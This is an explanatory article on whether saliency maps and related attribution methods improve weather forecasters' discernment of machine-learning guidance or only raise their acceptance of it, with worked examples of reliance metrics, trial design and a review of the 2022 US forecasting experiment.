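# Whether saliency explanations improve weather forecasters' decisions or only their acceptance of AI guidance

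## What forecasters are shown when AI guidance is explained

Before issuing a forecast or warning, weather forecasters consult guidance, which is any model output that bears on the decision. For decades, most guidance came from computer models that solve the equations of atmospheric physics. A growing share now comes from machine-learning models, which developers fit to records of past weather instead of programming them with physical laws. These are often neural networks, which calculate predictions using many adjustable numbers that people can't interpret by reading them. Researchers have responded with explanation methods, which describe what drove a prediction. One widely used form is the saliency map, a heat map over the input fields or image that marks which places most influenced the prediction. It is an open question whether saliency maps help forecasters tell good guidance from bad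 or only make them readier to accept the model's output.

### How a forecaster works

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, for example, use AI systems as guidance alongside established weather models, satellite analysis and their own experience. They began doing so in the 2025 season after a period of testing, according to Wallace Hogsett, a science operations officer at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), whose remarks appear in WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026). US forecasters also have the National Blend of Models, which merges numerical predictions and post-processed data into one calibrated set of products, according to NOAA's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 4.3* (2025).

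Forecasters have to read any explanation of a model's output in the same short time they have to make decisions. Korea's weather agency produces 2.2 terabytes of data a day for its forecasts (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*), and its forecasters must make short-range decisions quickly while watching for sudden extremes. According to US Harbors' *New Hazardous Weather Warning System Proves its Mettle* (2025), the National Weather Service office in St. Louis issued 20 tornado warnings and 30 severe storm warnings during the tornado outbreak of 13 to 16 March 2025. That is an average of about one every two hours, though storms tend to come in bursts.

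In the end, the forecaster issues either a warning, which is a yes-or-no decision about a particular storm, or a probability. The Storm Prediction Center, the national office for severe thunderstorms, publishes probability outlooks. Oklahoma Mesonet's *Day 3 Probabilistic Severe Weather Outlook* defines the number on the map as the chance of severe weather within 25 miles of a point. A forecaster who draws a 15% area is therefore claiming that severe weather will occur within 25 miles of a given point there in about 15 of every 100 such forecasts.

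The next step is verification, which scores forecasts against what observers later report. Colorado State University's *Severe Verification Forecasts Issued* (2026), for instance, plots machine-learning forecasts next to the official outlooks and overlays a dot for each report of a tornado, hail or damaging wind. Scores for yes-or-no forecasts use counts of hits, misses and false alarms. Suppose a forecaster warns on 12 storms, 8 of them turn out severe, and 2 other severe storms strike without a warning. The probability of detection is 8 out of 10, or 0.80. The false alarm ratio is 4 out of 12, or 0.33. The critical success index, which divides hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, is 8 out of 14, or 0.57.

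Meteorologists can usually check a forecast against the actual weather within hours or days, an advantage over many other fields in which people consult AI systems. But they need many cases to judge how good the guidance is. AI models identified the likely track and intensity of Hurricane Melissa in 2025 earlier than some traditional guidance did, but WLRN reports that forecasters cautioned against concluding much from a single storm.

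### Two kinds of machine-learning guidance

Some machine-learning models estimate the probability of a hazard for one storm or place. The most established American example is ProbSevere, a joint product of NOAA and the Cooperative Institute for Meteorological Satellite Studies (CIMSS) in Wisconsin. According to CIMSS's *ProbSevere Quick Guide* (2025), the system tracks each storm in radar and satellite imagery, extracts the storm's attributes, and adds data on the surrounding atmosphere. It then computes four probabilities for the next hour: hail at least an inch across, gusts of at least 58 miles an hour, a tornado, and any of these. Its models are gradient-boosted decision trees, large collections of small branching rules in which each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Other hazard models work directly on images, such as CIMSS's LightningCast, which uses satellite imagery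 to estimate the probability of lightning within 60 minutes.

Global models instead take in gridded fields of temperature, wind, pressure and other atmospheric variables and output the same kind of fields for a later time. The forecaster reads the result much like the output of a physics-based model and must still judge what it implies for hail or flooding in a given county. Their main attraction is speed. Jacob Carley of the National Weather Service says in WVTF's *NOAA and the AI frontier* (2026) that one run of the physics-based global model can occupy tens of thousands of processors and takes about two and a half hours. According to ForecastWatch, NOAA's AI ensemble, 31 parallel forecasts that together indicate the uncertainty, needs only 9% of the computing power of its physics-based counterpart.

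Both kinds are in operational use. ProbSevere's third version went into operation at NOAA in August 2025 (CIMSS, *ProbSevere v3*), and NOAA added three global systems in December 2025: a single AI forecast, an AI ensemble, and a hybrid that pools the AI ensemble with the physics-based one. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run its own AI model alongside its physics-based system since February 2025, and in ensemble form since July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). The second version dates from 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). But adoption is uneven. Britain's Met Office still builds its forecasts on physics-based models, and its *Exploring future forecasting* describes its work with Google's latest model as experimental.

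People want explanations of AI weather models because of how the models acquire their skill. A physics-based model obeys conservation laws because its developers wrote them in, and forecasters have had decades to learn where it goes wrong. An AI weather model has to infer its internal rules from examples, as Higgs (2026) points out on a University of Reading blog about data assimilation (merging observations into models). A good average score does not show whether those rules are physically sensible or are shortcuts that held in the training data and will fail in an unusual storm.

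### How a saliency map is made

Kim and colleagues worked with a neural network that forecasts rain from recent radar images. It receives seven images at ten-minute intervals and assigns each place on the map to no rain, light rain or heavy rain for each of the next six hours. To make a saliency map for this network, an analyst first picks a single output number, such as the score for heavy rain at one location an hour from now. This choice is easy to overlook, but it matters because a different location or lead time can give a different map. A global model has a vast number of outputs to choose from.

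The analyst then runs the model on the day's data and computes how much a tiny change in each input value would change the chosen number. If *f* is the chosen output and *x*ᵢ is one input value, such as the radar reading in one pixel, this quantity is the gradient ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ. Backpropagation, which engineers already use to train neural networks, computes all these derivatives in one backward pass through the network. Finally, the analyst colours each pixel by the size of its derivative and lays the colours over the radar image. Meteorologists have long done something similar with physics-based models. Higgs notes that the gradient method is related to adjoint sensitivity, which traces how a small disturbance in a model's starting conditions would alter a chosen feature of the forecast.

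The plain gradient measures the effect of a small change in an input, which may be nothing even when the input matters a great deal. This well-known weakness is called saturation. If a storm is so violent that the model's hail probability is 99%, for example, slightly weaker radar echoes would leave it at 99%. The derivatives are then close to zero, and the map is pale over the echoes that produced the forecast.

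Integrated gradients, a method that Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017, deals with saturation by measuring the gradient at many points along a path. The path starts from a baseline, a reference input that stands for "nothing there" or "nothing unusual", and ends at the actual input. For input *i* the attribution is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

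where *x* is the actual input, *x*′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 (all baseline) to 1 (all actual input). In words: average the gradient along the path, then multiply by how far the input moved. The attributions of all the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for the baseline, so each input receives a definite share of that difference.

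Suppose a made-up model computes the probability of severe weather by multiplying instability (the energy available for rising air) by wind shear (the change of wind with height), both on a scale from 0 to 1. For a storm with instability 0.8 and shear 0.5, the model gives 0.40. The gradient for instability equals the shear, 0.5, and the gradient for shear equals the instability, 0.8, so shear would look like the more important input on a plain gradient map.

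Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero for both inputs gives instability and shear equal credit. At fraction α of the way along the path, instability is 0.8α and shear is 0.5α. The gradient for instability is 0.5α, which averages 0.25 over the path, so instability gets 0.25 times 0.8, or 0.20. The gradient for shear is 0.8α, which averages 0.40, so shear gets 0.40 times 0.5, also 0.20. If the analyst instead uses an ordinary storm as the baseline, with an instability of 0.4 and the same shear of 0.5, shear gets no credit because it doesn't change along the path, and instability gets 0.4 times 0.5, again 0.20.

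| Method | Instability | Wind shear | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.50 | 0.80 | no direct meaning |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients, ordinary storm as baseline | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The storm, the model and the forecast are the same in every row, but shear is the leading factor, equally important or irrelevant depending on the method and the baseline. Each result is correct for the comparison it makes. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Prediction* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes how the baseline in weather applications can be a blurred copy of the input. A blank radar image would be another natural choice. A forecaster can't tell from the finished colours which baseline the developer picked.

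Two more methods are common in the weather literature. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the feature maps inside an image network, then adds them into one coarse heat map. The map shows which areas were influential, but Yang and colleagues note of a rainfall application that it does not show which variable mattered there. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it.

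All these methods work backwards through a neural network, but ProbSevere uses decision trees. Their output changes in steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. For such models, analysts usually use Shapley values, which come from game theory. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that input is added to every possible combination of the others. In the example with a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are also 0.20 and 0.20. The number of combinations doubles with each added input, so a popular tool called SHAP approximates the values. Saliency maps, Shapley values and the other methods described here are all forms of feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction.

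### This storm, storms in general, and displays that explain nothing

A saliency map is a local explanation, meaning that it explains one prediction for one storm at one moment. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole set of cases. A common global method is permutation importance, in which the analyst shuffles the values of a single input among all the storms in a test set and measures how much the model's skill drops. A large drop means that the model relies heavily on that input.

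*ProbSevere version 3* (2024) offers a global explanation of this general type. Its analysis of predictor importance found that several radar, lightning, satellite and numerical-model fields contribute strongly to the predictions, which is consistent with what meteorologists already knew about severe storms. This is a reason to think the model is sound overall, but it doesn't help a forecaster who suspects that the model is wrong about a particular storm, perhaps because of a bad radar reading.

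The ProbSevere screen shows forecasters probabilities and input values for each storm, but neither a local nor a global explanation. Coloured contours surround each storm, and a list appears when the forecaster moves the mouse over one. CIMSS's *NOAA ProbSevere v3 file format description* (2025) gives a sample, refreshed every two minutes, with probabilities of 11% for any severe weather, 1% for hail, 7% for wind and 2% for a tornado. More than a dozen lines of input values follow, including an estimated hail size of 0.3 inches and a lightning rate of four flashes a minute. A forecaster may well infer that the small hail estimate is keeping the hail probability down, but the list does not show how much any input contributed to any of the probabilities.

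A list of input values can still help an expert spot an absurd input or notice that the storm is of a type the model handles badly. The CIMSS guide, for example, warns that shallow storms with little lightning often get low probabilities. But the best-known trial with US forecasters, in 2022, used a panel that compared five input values with those of past severe storms, so it did not test saliency maps.

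### Error detector or sales pitch

Advocates of explanation in meteorology mostly want it to help forecasters detect errors. A forecaster knows what should matter for hail. If a map shows that a high hail probability depends on a patch of radar interference at the edge of the image, the forecaster can discount it, and if the map highlights the storm's core, the forecaster can accept it. McGovern, Bostrom and colleagues (2022), in *NSF AI Institute for Research on Trustworthy AI*, observe that many users want to know whether what a model has learned is physically plausible, meaning consistent with their understanding of the atmosphere. Yang and colleagues add that users' trust can rise when a model's logic fits that understanding.

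Explanations sometimes appear to help detect forecast errors. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes a 2021 study that applied LIME to seasonal rainfall forecasts for the western United States. LIME perturbs the inputs slightly and fits a simple linear model to the results. The forecast for 2016 was wrong, and LIME attributed the error largely to weak El Niño conditions. But the researchers already knew the forecast had failed. A forecaster on shift has the much harder task of recognizing from the explanation that a forecast is wrong before the weather arrives.

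The rival expectation is that an explanation persuades forecasters whether or not the model is right. McGovern and colleagues themselves warn that "AI that convinces the user without actually informing them is manipulative". Their example is imagery from generative models, whose fine detail can look more accurate than it is and so give users unearned confidence in a forecast. Saliency maps seem open to a similar problem because they show where the influential inputs were, but not whether the model drew the right conclusion from them. For example, two storms may have equally strong cores, but only one drops large hail. A model that predicts hail for both may produce a bright patch over the core in both cases. A forecaster who found both maps physically plausible would then accept the correct forecast and the false alarm with the same added confidence.

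Neither expectation necessarily holds everywhere. A busy forecaster may ignore the map, and an odd-looking map may lead an expert to reject guidance that was right. The technical problems have also persisted since 2022. A 2026 EGU conference session, *Building Trust in Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Science*, still lists diagnosing failure modes (situations in which a model goes wrong) as a goal of explanation, and notes that current methods are often limited on large weather problems. Error detection also depends on whether the maps faithfully reflect the model's computation, which is a separate issue.

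The two expectations differ over wrong guidance. If explanations expose errors, forecasters who see them should accept wrong guidance less often and still accept right guidance, whereas if explanations only persuade, forecasters should accept both more often. Many of the measures evaluators often use cannot distinguish these effects. *ProbSevere version 3* reports that most forecasters in simulated real-time tests from 2021 to 2023 preferred the new version to the old, partly because it improved their confidence in the predictions. Those tests compared two models and involved no saliency maps, but an explanation would also score well on this measure whether it informed forecasters or only reassured them. Even a better verification score can mislead, because when a model is right most of the time, anything that makes forecasters follow it more closely, including an explanation with no information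 in it, can improve their average score.

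## How to tell a better decision from readier acceptance

To separate the two effects, an evaluator has to look at cases where the forecaster and the guidance disagree. If both already favour a warning, the evaluator can't learn anything about acceptance from it, because the forecaster would have issued it anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how people use AI advice when one outcome is much rarer than the other, makes the same point. In a yes-or-no decision, exactly one side is right in every disagreement, which simplifies the arithmetic.

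### How accuracy can rise without discernment

Let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the guidance is right. Let *a*₁ be the rate at which forecasters accept the guidance when it is right, and *a*₀ the rate at which they accept it when it is wrong. A final decision is correct if the forecaster either accepts right guidance or rejects wrong guidance, so

$$\text{share correct} = q\,a_1 + (1-q)(1-a_0)$$

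The gap between *a*₁, the rate at which forecasters accept right guidance, and *a*₀, the rate at which they accept wrong guidance, measures discernment, the ability to tell the two apart. A display that raises both rates by *d* leaves this gap unchanged but can still increase the share of correct decisions. If the guidance is right in a share *q* of disagreements, correct acceptances rise by *qd* and correct rejections fall by (1 − *q*)*d*, so the share of correct decisions changes by *d*(2*q* − 1). This is a gain whenever the guidance is right in more than half of the disagreements.

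The table starts with forecasters who accept guidance half the time, whether it is right or wrong, and shows what happens when a display changes their acceptance rate for right guidance, wrong guidance, or both by 0.2.

| Effect of the display | *a*₁ | *a*₀ | Share correct, *q* = 0.7 | Share correct, *q* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| More acceptance of all guidance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
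| More acceptance of right guidance only | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Less acceptance of wrong guidance only | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Less acceptance of all guidance | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

When *q* is 0.7, a display that only persuades forecasters to accept guidance more often would raise accuracy from 0.50 to 0.58, while one that only helps them reject wrong guidance would raise it to 0.56. A weather agency that chose between the two on average accuracy would therefore pick the persuasive display, even though it doesn't help forecasters tell right guidance from wrong.

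Both values of *q* could occur with the same model. For example, it might be right in 70% of disagreements over ordinary storms but only 30% over a type it handles badly, such as the shallow storms with little lightning that ProbSevere's developers warn about. If nine in ten disagreements concern ordinary storms, persuasion raises overall accuracy by about 6 percentage points but lowers it by 8 points on the unusual storms, where the forecaster's own judgement was most useful.

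*q* can be much lower than the model's overall accuracy because it counts only the cases where forecaster and guidance disagree. Suppose that, in 100 storms, both are right on 75, both are wrong on 5, and they disagree on 20, with the guidance right on 12 of those. The guidance is then right 87% of the time and the forecaster 83%, but *q* is only 0.6. For yes-or-no decisions, *q* exceeds one half exactly when the guidance is more accurate overall than the unaided forecaster. As models improve, accepting the guidance indiscriminately therefore improves accuracy more, and average accuracy becomes a worse test of an explanation.

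Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive the same straight-line relation for settings where nobody records a first answer, using the AI's overall accuracy in place of *q*. In their example, an AI is right 70% of the time, and people who follow half of its recommendations at random are right 50% of the time. With one explanation, people follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them right. With another, they follow 90%, including every wrong one. Both explanations raise accuracy to 60%. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, report something like the second, less welcome pattern in practice. Explanations made people's judgements of used-car prices more accurate, but did so by making people follow the AI more, whether or not it was correct.

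### The published measure and its refinements

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) turned the two rates into a standard measure. Participants answer alone, see the AI's advice, and may then revise their answer. When a participant starts wrong and the advice is right, "relative AI reliance" is the share of cases in which they switch to the advice, which is *a*₁. When a participant starts right and the advice is wrong, "relative self-reliance" is the share in which they keep their answer, which is 1 − *a*₀.

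The researchers tried it on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's verdict. The other also saw the words that had counted towards that verdict, highlighted by LIME, the method from the seasonal rainfall example. The model was right 86% of the time, but they chose each person's 16 reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. Explanations raised *a*₁ from 0.30 to 0.39, while *a*₀ went from 0.28 to 0.31, a change well within what chance could produce. The gap between the two widened from about 1 percentage point to about 8.

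This looks like a gain in discernment, and the choice of reviews supports that. Participants working alone were right about 55% of the time, slightly more often than the advice, so *q* was a little under one half and accepting the advice indiscriminately could not have raised accuracy. Yet after participants saw the advice, accuracy rose 2.5 points in the group with explanations and fell 1.6 points in the group without them.

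But the gain came from accepting right advice, not from catching errors. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that the highlighted words may have taught participants something about the task, which is plausible because people barely beat chance at spotting fake reviews. An experienced forecaster has less to learn from seeing that a storm's core matters for hail. A later study using the same measure, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), found that example-based explanations made people more likely to accept right advice but less likely to reject wrong advice.

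Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for cases where the person and the AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone. This is a stricter standard than a positive gap, and neither of their groups met it. To beat the AI, a person must gain more by rejecting wrong advice than they lose by rejecting right advice, which means (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*₀) > *q*(1 − *a*₁). When *q* is 0.7, the forecasters in the table who accept 70% of right guidance and 50% of wrong guidance don't meet this condition. They can tell the two apart to some degree, but they are right in only 64% of disagreements and would be right in 70% if they always followed the guidance.

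Another difficulty is that the guidance can be judged right or wrong only in hindsight. Forecasters cannot detect some errors from the information they have, and no explanation could bring *a*₀ to zero for those errors. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It splits the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from accepting too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from accepting in the wrong cases.

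Suppose *q* is again 0.7 and the evidence on the screen would let an ideal forecaster tell in every disagreement whether the guidance is right. A real forecaster who accepts the guidance in half of these cases at random is right 50% of the time. An ideal forecaster held to the same acceptance rate would accept only correct guidance and be right 80% of the time. Reliance loss is therefore 20 points (100 minus 80) and discrimination loss is 30 (80 minus 50). If a persuasive display raises random acceptance to 70%, the acceptance rate is ideal and reliance loss disappears. Accuracy rises to 58% only because the forecaster accepts the guidance more often, and discrimination loss grows to 42 points (100 minus 58).

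Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The participants accepted too much advice, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, which a general instruction to trust the AI less would not fix.

### When the forecast is a probability

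A forecaster who issues probabilities seldom accepts or rejects guidance outright. More often, the forecast moves part of the way. Research on advice-taking measures this with the weight on advice, which is the distance moved divided by the distance available:

$$w = \frac{\text{final forecast} - \text{first forecast}}{\text{guidance} - \text{first forecast}}$$

If a forecaster starts at 0.2 and the guidance is 0.6, a final forecast of 0.3 gives the guidance a weight of 0.25, and one of 0.5 gives it a weight of 0.75. Meteorologists commonly verify such forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

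| Final forecast | Weight on advice | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Moving a forecast probability to 0.5 instead of 0.3 improves the Brier score by 0.24 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.16 if it does not. The larger move improves the average score if the event happens in more than 40% of such cases. A display that makes forecasters put more weight on all guidance will therefore improve their score if they were giving it too little, even if the display contains no information about the current storm.

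The counterpart of comparing *a*₁ with *a*₀ is to compare the average weight given to the guidance when it pulled the forecast towards the outcome with the average weight when it pulled the forecast away. A display that aids discernment should widen the difference. The comparison needs many cases, because even perfectly calibrated guidance at 0.6 would pull this forecaster the wrong way four times in ten.

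Trials often report the Brier skill score instead, which compares forecasts with a constant forecast of the event's average frequency. If severe weather occurs in 20% of cases, always forecasting 0.2 gives a Brier score of 0.16, so forecasts that score 0.12 have a skill score of 1 − 0.12/0.16, or 0.25. Flora, Gallo and colleagues (2024) used this score among others in the 2022 US trial, reported in *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance*. The score shows whether one group forecast better than another, but not whether the better group was more discerning.

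### Why questionnaires measure neither rate

Evaluators often ask forecasters how much they trust the guidance, how confident they feel or how useful they found the explanation. A single rating of a system, or of a day's work, combines cases where the guidance was right with cases where it was wrong, so it can't show how often the forecaster accepted the guidance in each kind of case. Forecasters also usually give the rating before they know when the guidance was right.

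Trust and acceptance can also change independently, because trust is an attitude and acceptance is an action. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was 4.45 on a seven-point scale without explanations and 4.40 with them, but acceptance of right advice rose by 9 percentage points. Participants with more trust accepted more advice, both right and wrong. So even if explanations had raised trust, that would be weak evidence that participants had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

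Asking people directly how much they rely on the AI works somewhat better, but not well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance explained about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's recommendation. Those who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less. An evaluator could read their answers as a failure to gain users' acceptance, even though a careful forecaster should check the evidence.

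Forecasts can improve without forecasters feeling more confident. In the 2022 trial, forecasters with machine-learning guidance scored better than those without, but Flora and colleagues found no significant difference in how confident the two groups felt. Perceived usefulness is also a weak measure because people may rate an explanation they have barely read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87% of the participants who saw that explanation missed the instruction. The researchers concede that they hid it too well, and participants had little reason to read on because the AI agreed with everyone's first choice in that task. Still, those who missed it were doing the task competently, and their accuracy would not have shown that they had skipped the text.

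Questionnaires are useful for other purposes, such as finding out whether a display is confusing or whether forecasters would open it on a busy shift.

### A trial that would separate the effects

A suitable trial would randomly assign forecasters to four groups: no guidance, guidance alone, guidance with a saliency map, and guidance with an uninformative map. The difference between the first two groups would measure the value of the guidance, and the difference between the second and third would measure the total effect of the saliency map. The group with the uninformative map would show how much of that effect comes from merely having a picture that looks like an explanation. The 2022 trial had no guidance-only group, so it did not allow these comparisons.

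The uninformative map has to look credible. Forecasters would easily dismiss random speckle, so a smooth patch over the strongest radar echoes, drawn without reference to the model, would be better. If forecasters respond to it as they do to the real map, their response doesn't depend on what the real map shows about the model's computation. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan tested a random heat map in a 2019 experiment on hotel reviews, which Guo and colleagues reanalysed. Participants judged the reviews with an AI verdict and, in one condition, a random heat map over the words. Those who saw the random heat map accepted the AI's verdict more often than those who saw the verdict alone, and were also more accurate. The AI was consistently better than the participants at this task, so anything that made them accept its verdict more often would have improved their accuracy.

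The trial also has to establish what each forecaster would have done without the guidance. The direct way is to record a forecast before showing the guidance, but this changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues note that people may anchor on their first answer, and that answering alone first can reduce overreliance. A saliency map would then look safer in the trial than it would be on shift, where guidance is on the screen from the start. Including a no-guidance group partly solves this problem, because its forecasts for the same storms indicate what the other forecasters would probably have chosen.

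Finally, the trial needs enough wrong guidance. Suppose a saliency map reduces acceptance of wrong guidance from 0.50 to 0.35, which would be a large benefit. An 80% chance of detecting that fall at the 5% significance level requires about 170 decisions per group in which the guidance was wrong and the forecaster had started out right. If such cases make up a fifth of all decisions, each group needs about 840 decisions in total. If a fifth of the guidance is wrong but forecasters start out right in only 70% of those cases, each group needs about 1,200. Detecting a smaller fall, from 0.50 to 0.45, would take more than 1,500 of these wrong-guidance decisions per group. The analysis must also confirm that *a*₁ did not fall, because a map that made forecasters suspicious of all guidance would lower *a*₀ too.

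Small trials can also make a person seem discerning when they are not. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right 60% of the time and a person follows 95 of its 100 recommendations, choosing which ones at random, the person still has a 31% chance of outscoring the AI.

Organizers can shorten the trial by using archived storms and including more failures, as Schemmer and colleagues did with their reviews. If half of the decisions involve wrong guidance that the forecaster could have resisted, about 340 decisions per group are enough. When the guidance is right in half of the disagreements, 2*q* − 1 is zero, so indiscriminate acceptance has no effect on accuracy and any improvement must come from discernment. But forecasters may notice how often the guidance fails and become warier than they would be at work. Evaluators can put the measured *a*₁ and *a*₀ into the formula with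 the real value of *q* only if those rates would be the same at work.

These counts are too low because they treat every decision as independent. Some forecasters accept almost everything and others almost nothing, so 20 decisions by one person provide less information than 20 decisions by 20 people. With 20 wrong-guidance decisions per forecaster and a correlation of 0.1 between decisions by the same person, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, from 170 to about 490. Having each forecaster work under every condition avoids much of this increase, because each person's decisions in one condition can be compared with their own decisions in the others.

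Shared weather is harder to deal with, because if a dozen forecasters see the same misleading map on the same outbreak day, the trial has twelve responses to only one failure of the guidance. Spillner and colleagues handled a similar problem with a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between tasks. In a forecasting trial, the tasks would be storms grouped by weather day, and the number of separate days on which the guidance failed would limit the conclusions more than the number of forecasters would.

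## The 2022 forecasting trial with US meteorologists

The 2022 US trial falls well short of this design, but it randomly assigned participants to groups and scored their forecasts. It ran from 2 May to 3 June as part of the Spring Forecasting Experiment, an annual event at NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman, Oklahoma, where forecasters and researchers test new tools on live weather. Flora and colleagues compared outlooks that participants drew with and without machine-learning guidance for tornadoes, hail and wind. Everyone who received the guidance also got a graphic meant to explain it.

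### The guidance and its predictor panel

The guidance builds on the Warn-on-Forecast System, an experimental physics-based model. It covers a limited area, which its operators move each day to wherever severe storms look likely. Every half hour it produces 18 parallel forecasts on a 3-kilometre grid, reaching up to six hours ahead. Its developers want to help forecasters in the hours between a watch, which alerts a large region that severe storms are possible, and a warning, which is for a storm that is imminent or under way.

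Flora and colleagues trained machine-learning models to turn this output into probabilities. A program first combines a storm's positions over half an hour in the 18 forecasts into a single area, called an ensemble storm track. It also summarizes the storm's intensity, the surrounding air, and the size and shape of the track. The models use these summaries to estimate how likely the track is to contain a report of a tornado, hail at least an inch across, or gusts of at least 50 knots (58 miles an hour). For each hazard, the trial used both a logistic regression, which adds up the inputs with fixed weights and converts the total into a probability, and a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees.

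Participants opened the predictor panel by clicking on a storm track. The panel listed five input variables for the chosen hazard and marked where the storm's values fell among those of past storms with a report of that hazard. Each hazard had its own list, which was the same for every storm and for both kinds of model. Flora and colleagues chose the variables by combining several rankings of the inputs' overall importance with their own expertise.

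The only thing the panel shows about the model is which variables matter most on average. It does not attribute an individual prediction to its inputs, so it is not a saliency map. If the logistic regression gave a storm a 20% chance of severe hail and the random forest gave it 50%, the panel would be identical in both cases and couldn't explain the difference. NOAA's report on the 2022 experiment describes the panel as a "global perspective", although the values in it are those of the storm on the screen.

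Another limitation is that the panel compares the storm only with storms that turned out severe. For example, half of past hailstorms might have had an updraft about as strong as the current one. If 40% of harmless storms did too, the updraft would raise a 5% chance of hail to only about 6%. If 5% of harmless storms did, it would raise that chance to about 34%. The panel would look the same in both cases. The panel is better suited to exposing unusual inputs. If the model gave a high probability to a storm whose values all lay outside the range of past severe storms, a forecaster would have a reason to doubt the prediction.

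### How the groups worked

COVID-19 restrictions had moved the experiment online, and each day the organizers ran two groups in separate video meetings. Each group had two National Weather Service forecasters, whom Flora and colleagues call experts, and four to six "non-experts", many of whom were researchers or model developers who knew a great deal about severe storms. The Weather Service forecasters came from 25 local offices. They had applied to take part, and regional science chiefs had selected them.

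The organizers randomly assigned participants to work with or without the guidance, and participants switched groups during the week. For example, someone might work without the guidance from Monday to Wednesday and with it on Thursday and Friday. Each person therefore had at most two or three days to get used to the new products.

Both groups could consult all the ordinary Warn-on-Forecast products and any other weather information online. Only the experimental group was supposed to open the machine-learning products and the panel, but both groups used the same website. The organizers had no time to build a way of blocking access, so they relied on an honour system and frequently reminded the control group of the rule. If some control participants did look, the groups would have become more alike, which would make the guidance's benefit look smaller than it was. Facilitators also opened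 each experimental session with an overview of the Warn-on-Forecast System and the new products, so the groups may have differed in instruction as well as access.

Participants drew probability contours for two periods, 4 to 5 pm and 5 to 6 pm Central time. They drew a first version between 2:15 and 3:15 pm and then revised it using newer model output. The experimental group had the guidance from the start, so only the control group's outlooks indicate what those forecasters would have drawn without it.

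The number of participants is less clear. Flora and colleagues report 260 participants for the spring experiment as a whole, while NOAA's report describes 260 survey responses over 21 cases. NOAA's description fits this trial well, because two groups of six to eight people would produce between 252 and 336 responses in 21 days. Most people attended for a single week, which suggests that about 60 to 80 different people took part.

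### Better outlooks with the guidance

Flora and colleagues scored the final outlooks against storm reports, counting the event as having happened at every point within about 25 miles of a report. One of their measures, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen point where the event happened than to one where it did not. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. The experts with machine-learning guidance scored 0.91 for hail, 0.90 for wind and 0.83 for tornadoes, all higher than the scores of the experts without it.

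This measure inflates scores for forecasts of rare events, because forecasters get credit for the many quiet places where nobody expected a storm. Flora and colleagues therefore also used the performance diagram, which plots the probability of detection against the success ratio (one minus the false alarm ratio) as the probability threshold for counting a forecast as a "yes" changes. The area under this curve was 20 to 25% larger for the experts with guidance for hail and wind, and over 50% larger for tornadoes. The tornado figure rests on only 70 reports in the forecast areas and hours of the whole trial, compared with 815 for damaging wind, and Flora and colleagues advise caution. The experts with guidance also had the best Brier skill score for all three hazards.

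The gain for wind may partly reflect how people report damage. They often report fallen trees as wind damage even when the gust was below the severe threshold. The models were trained on such reports, and Flora and colleagues scored the outlooks against them. Flora and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters who followed the guidance may have improved more at predicting where reports would come from than at predicting severe wind.

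Participants also rated the previous day's outlooks on a five-point scale, using storm reports, official warnings and radar estimates of hail size. They rated the experts' outlooks significantly higher with guidance than without it for all three hazards. The non-experts' outlooks, which the organizers averaged into a consensus, also rated higher with guidance, but not significantly. NOAA's report describes some other comparisons that year as blind, but not these ratings. Raters who knew which outlooks were made with guidance might have favoured them. Some raters had also helped draw the outlooks, though most ratings were of other people's work.

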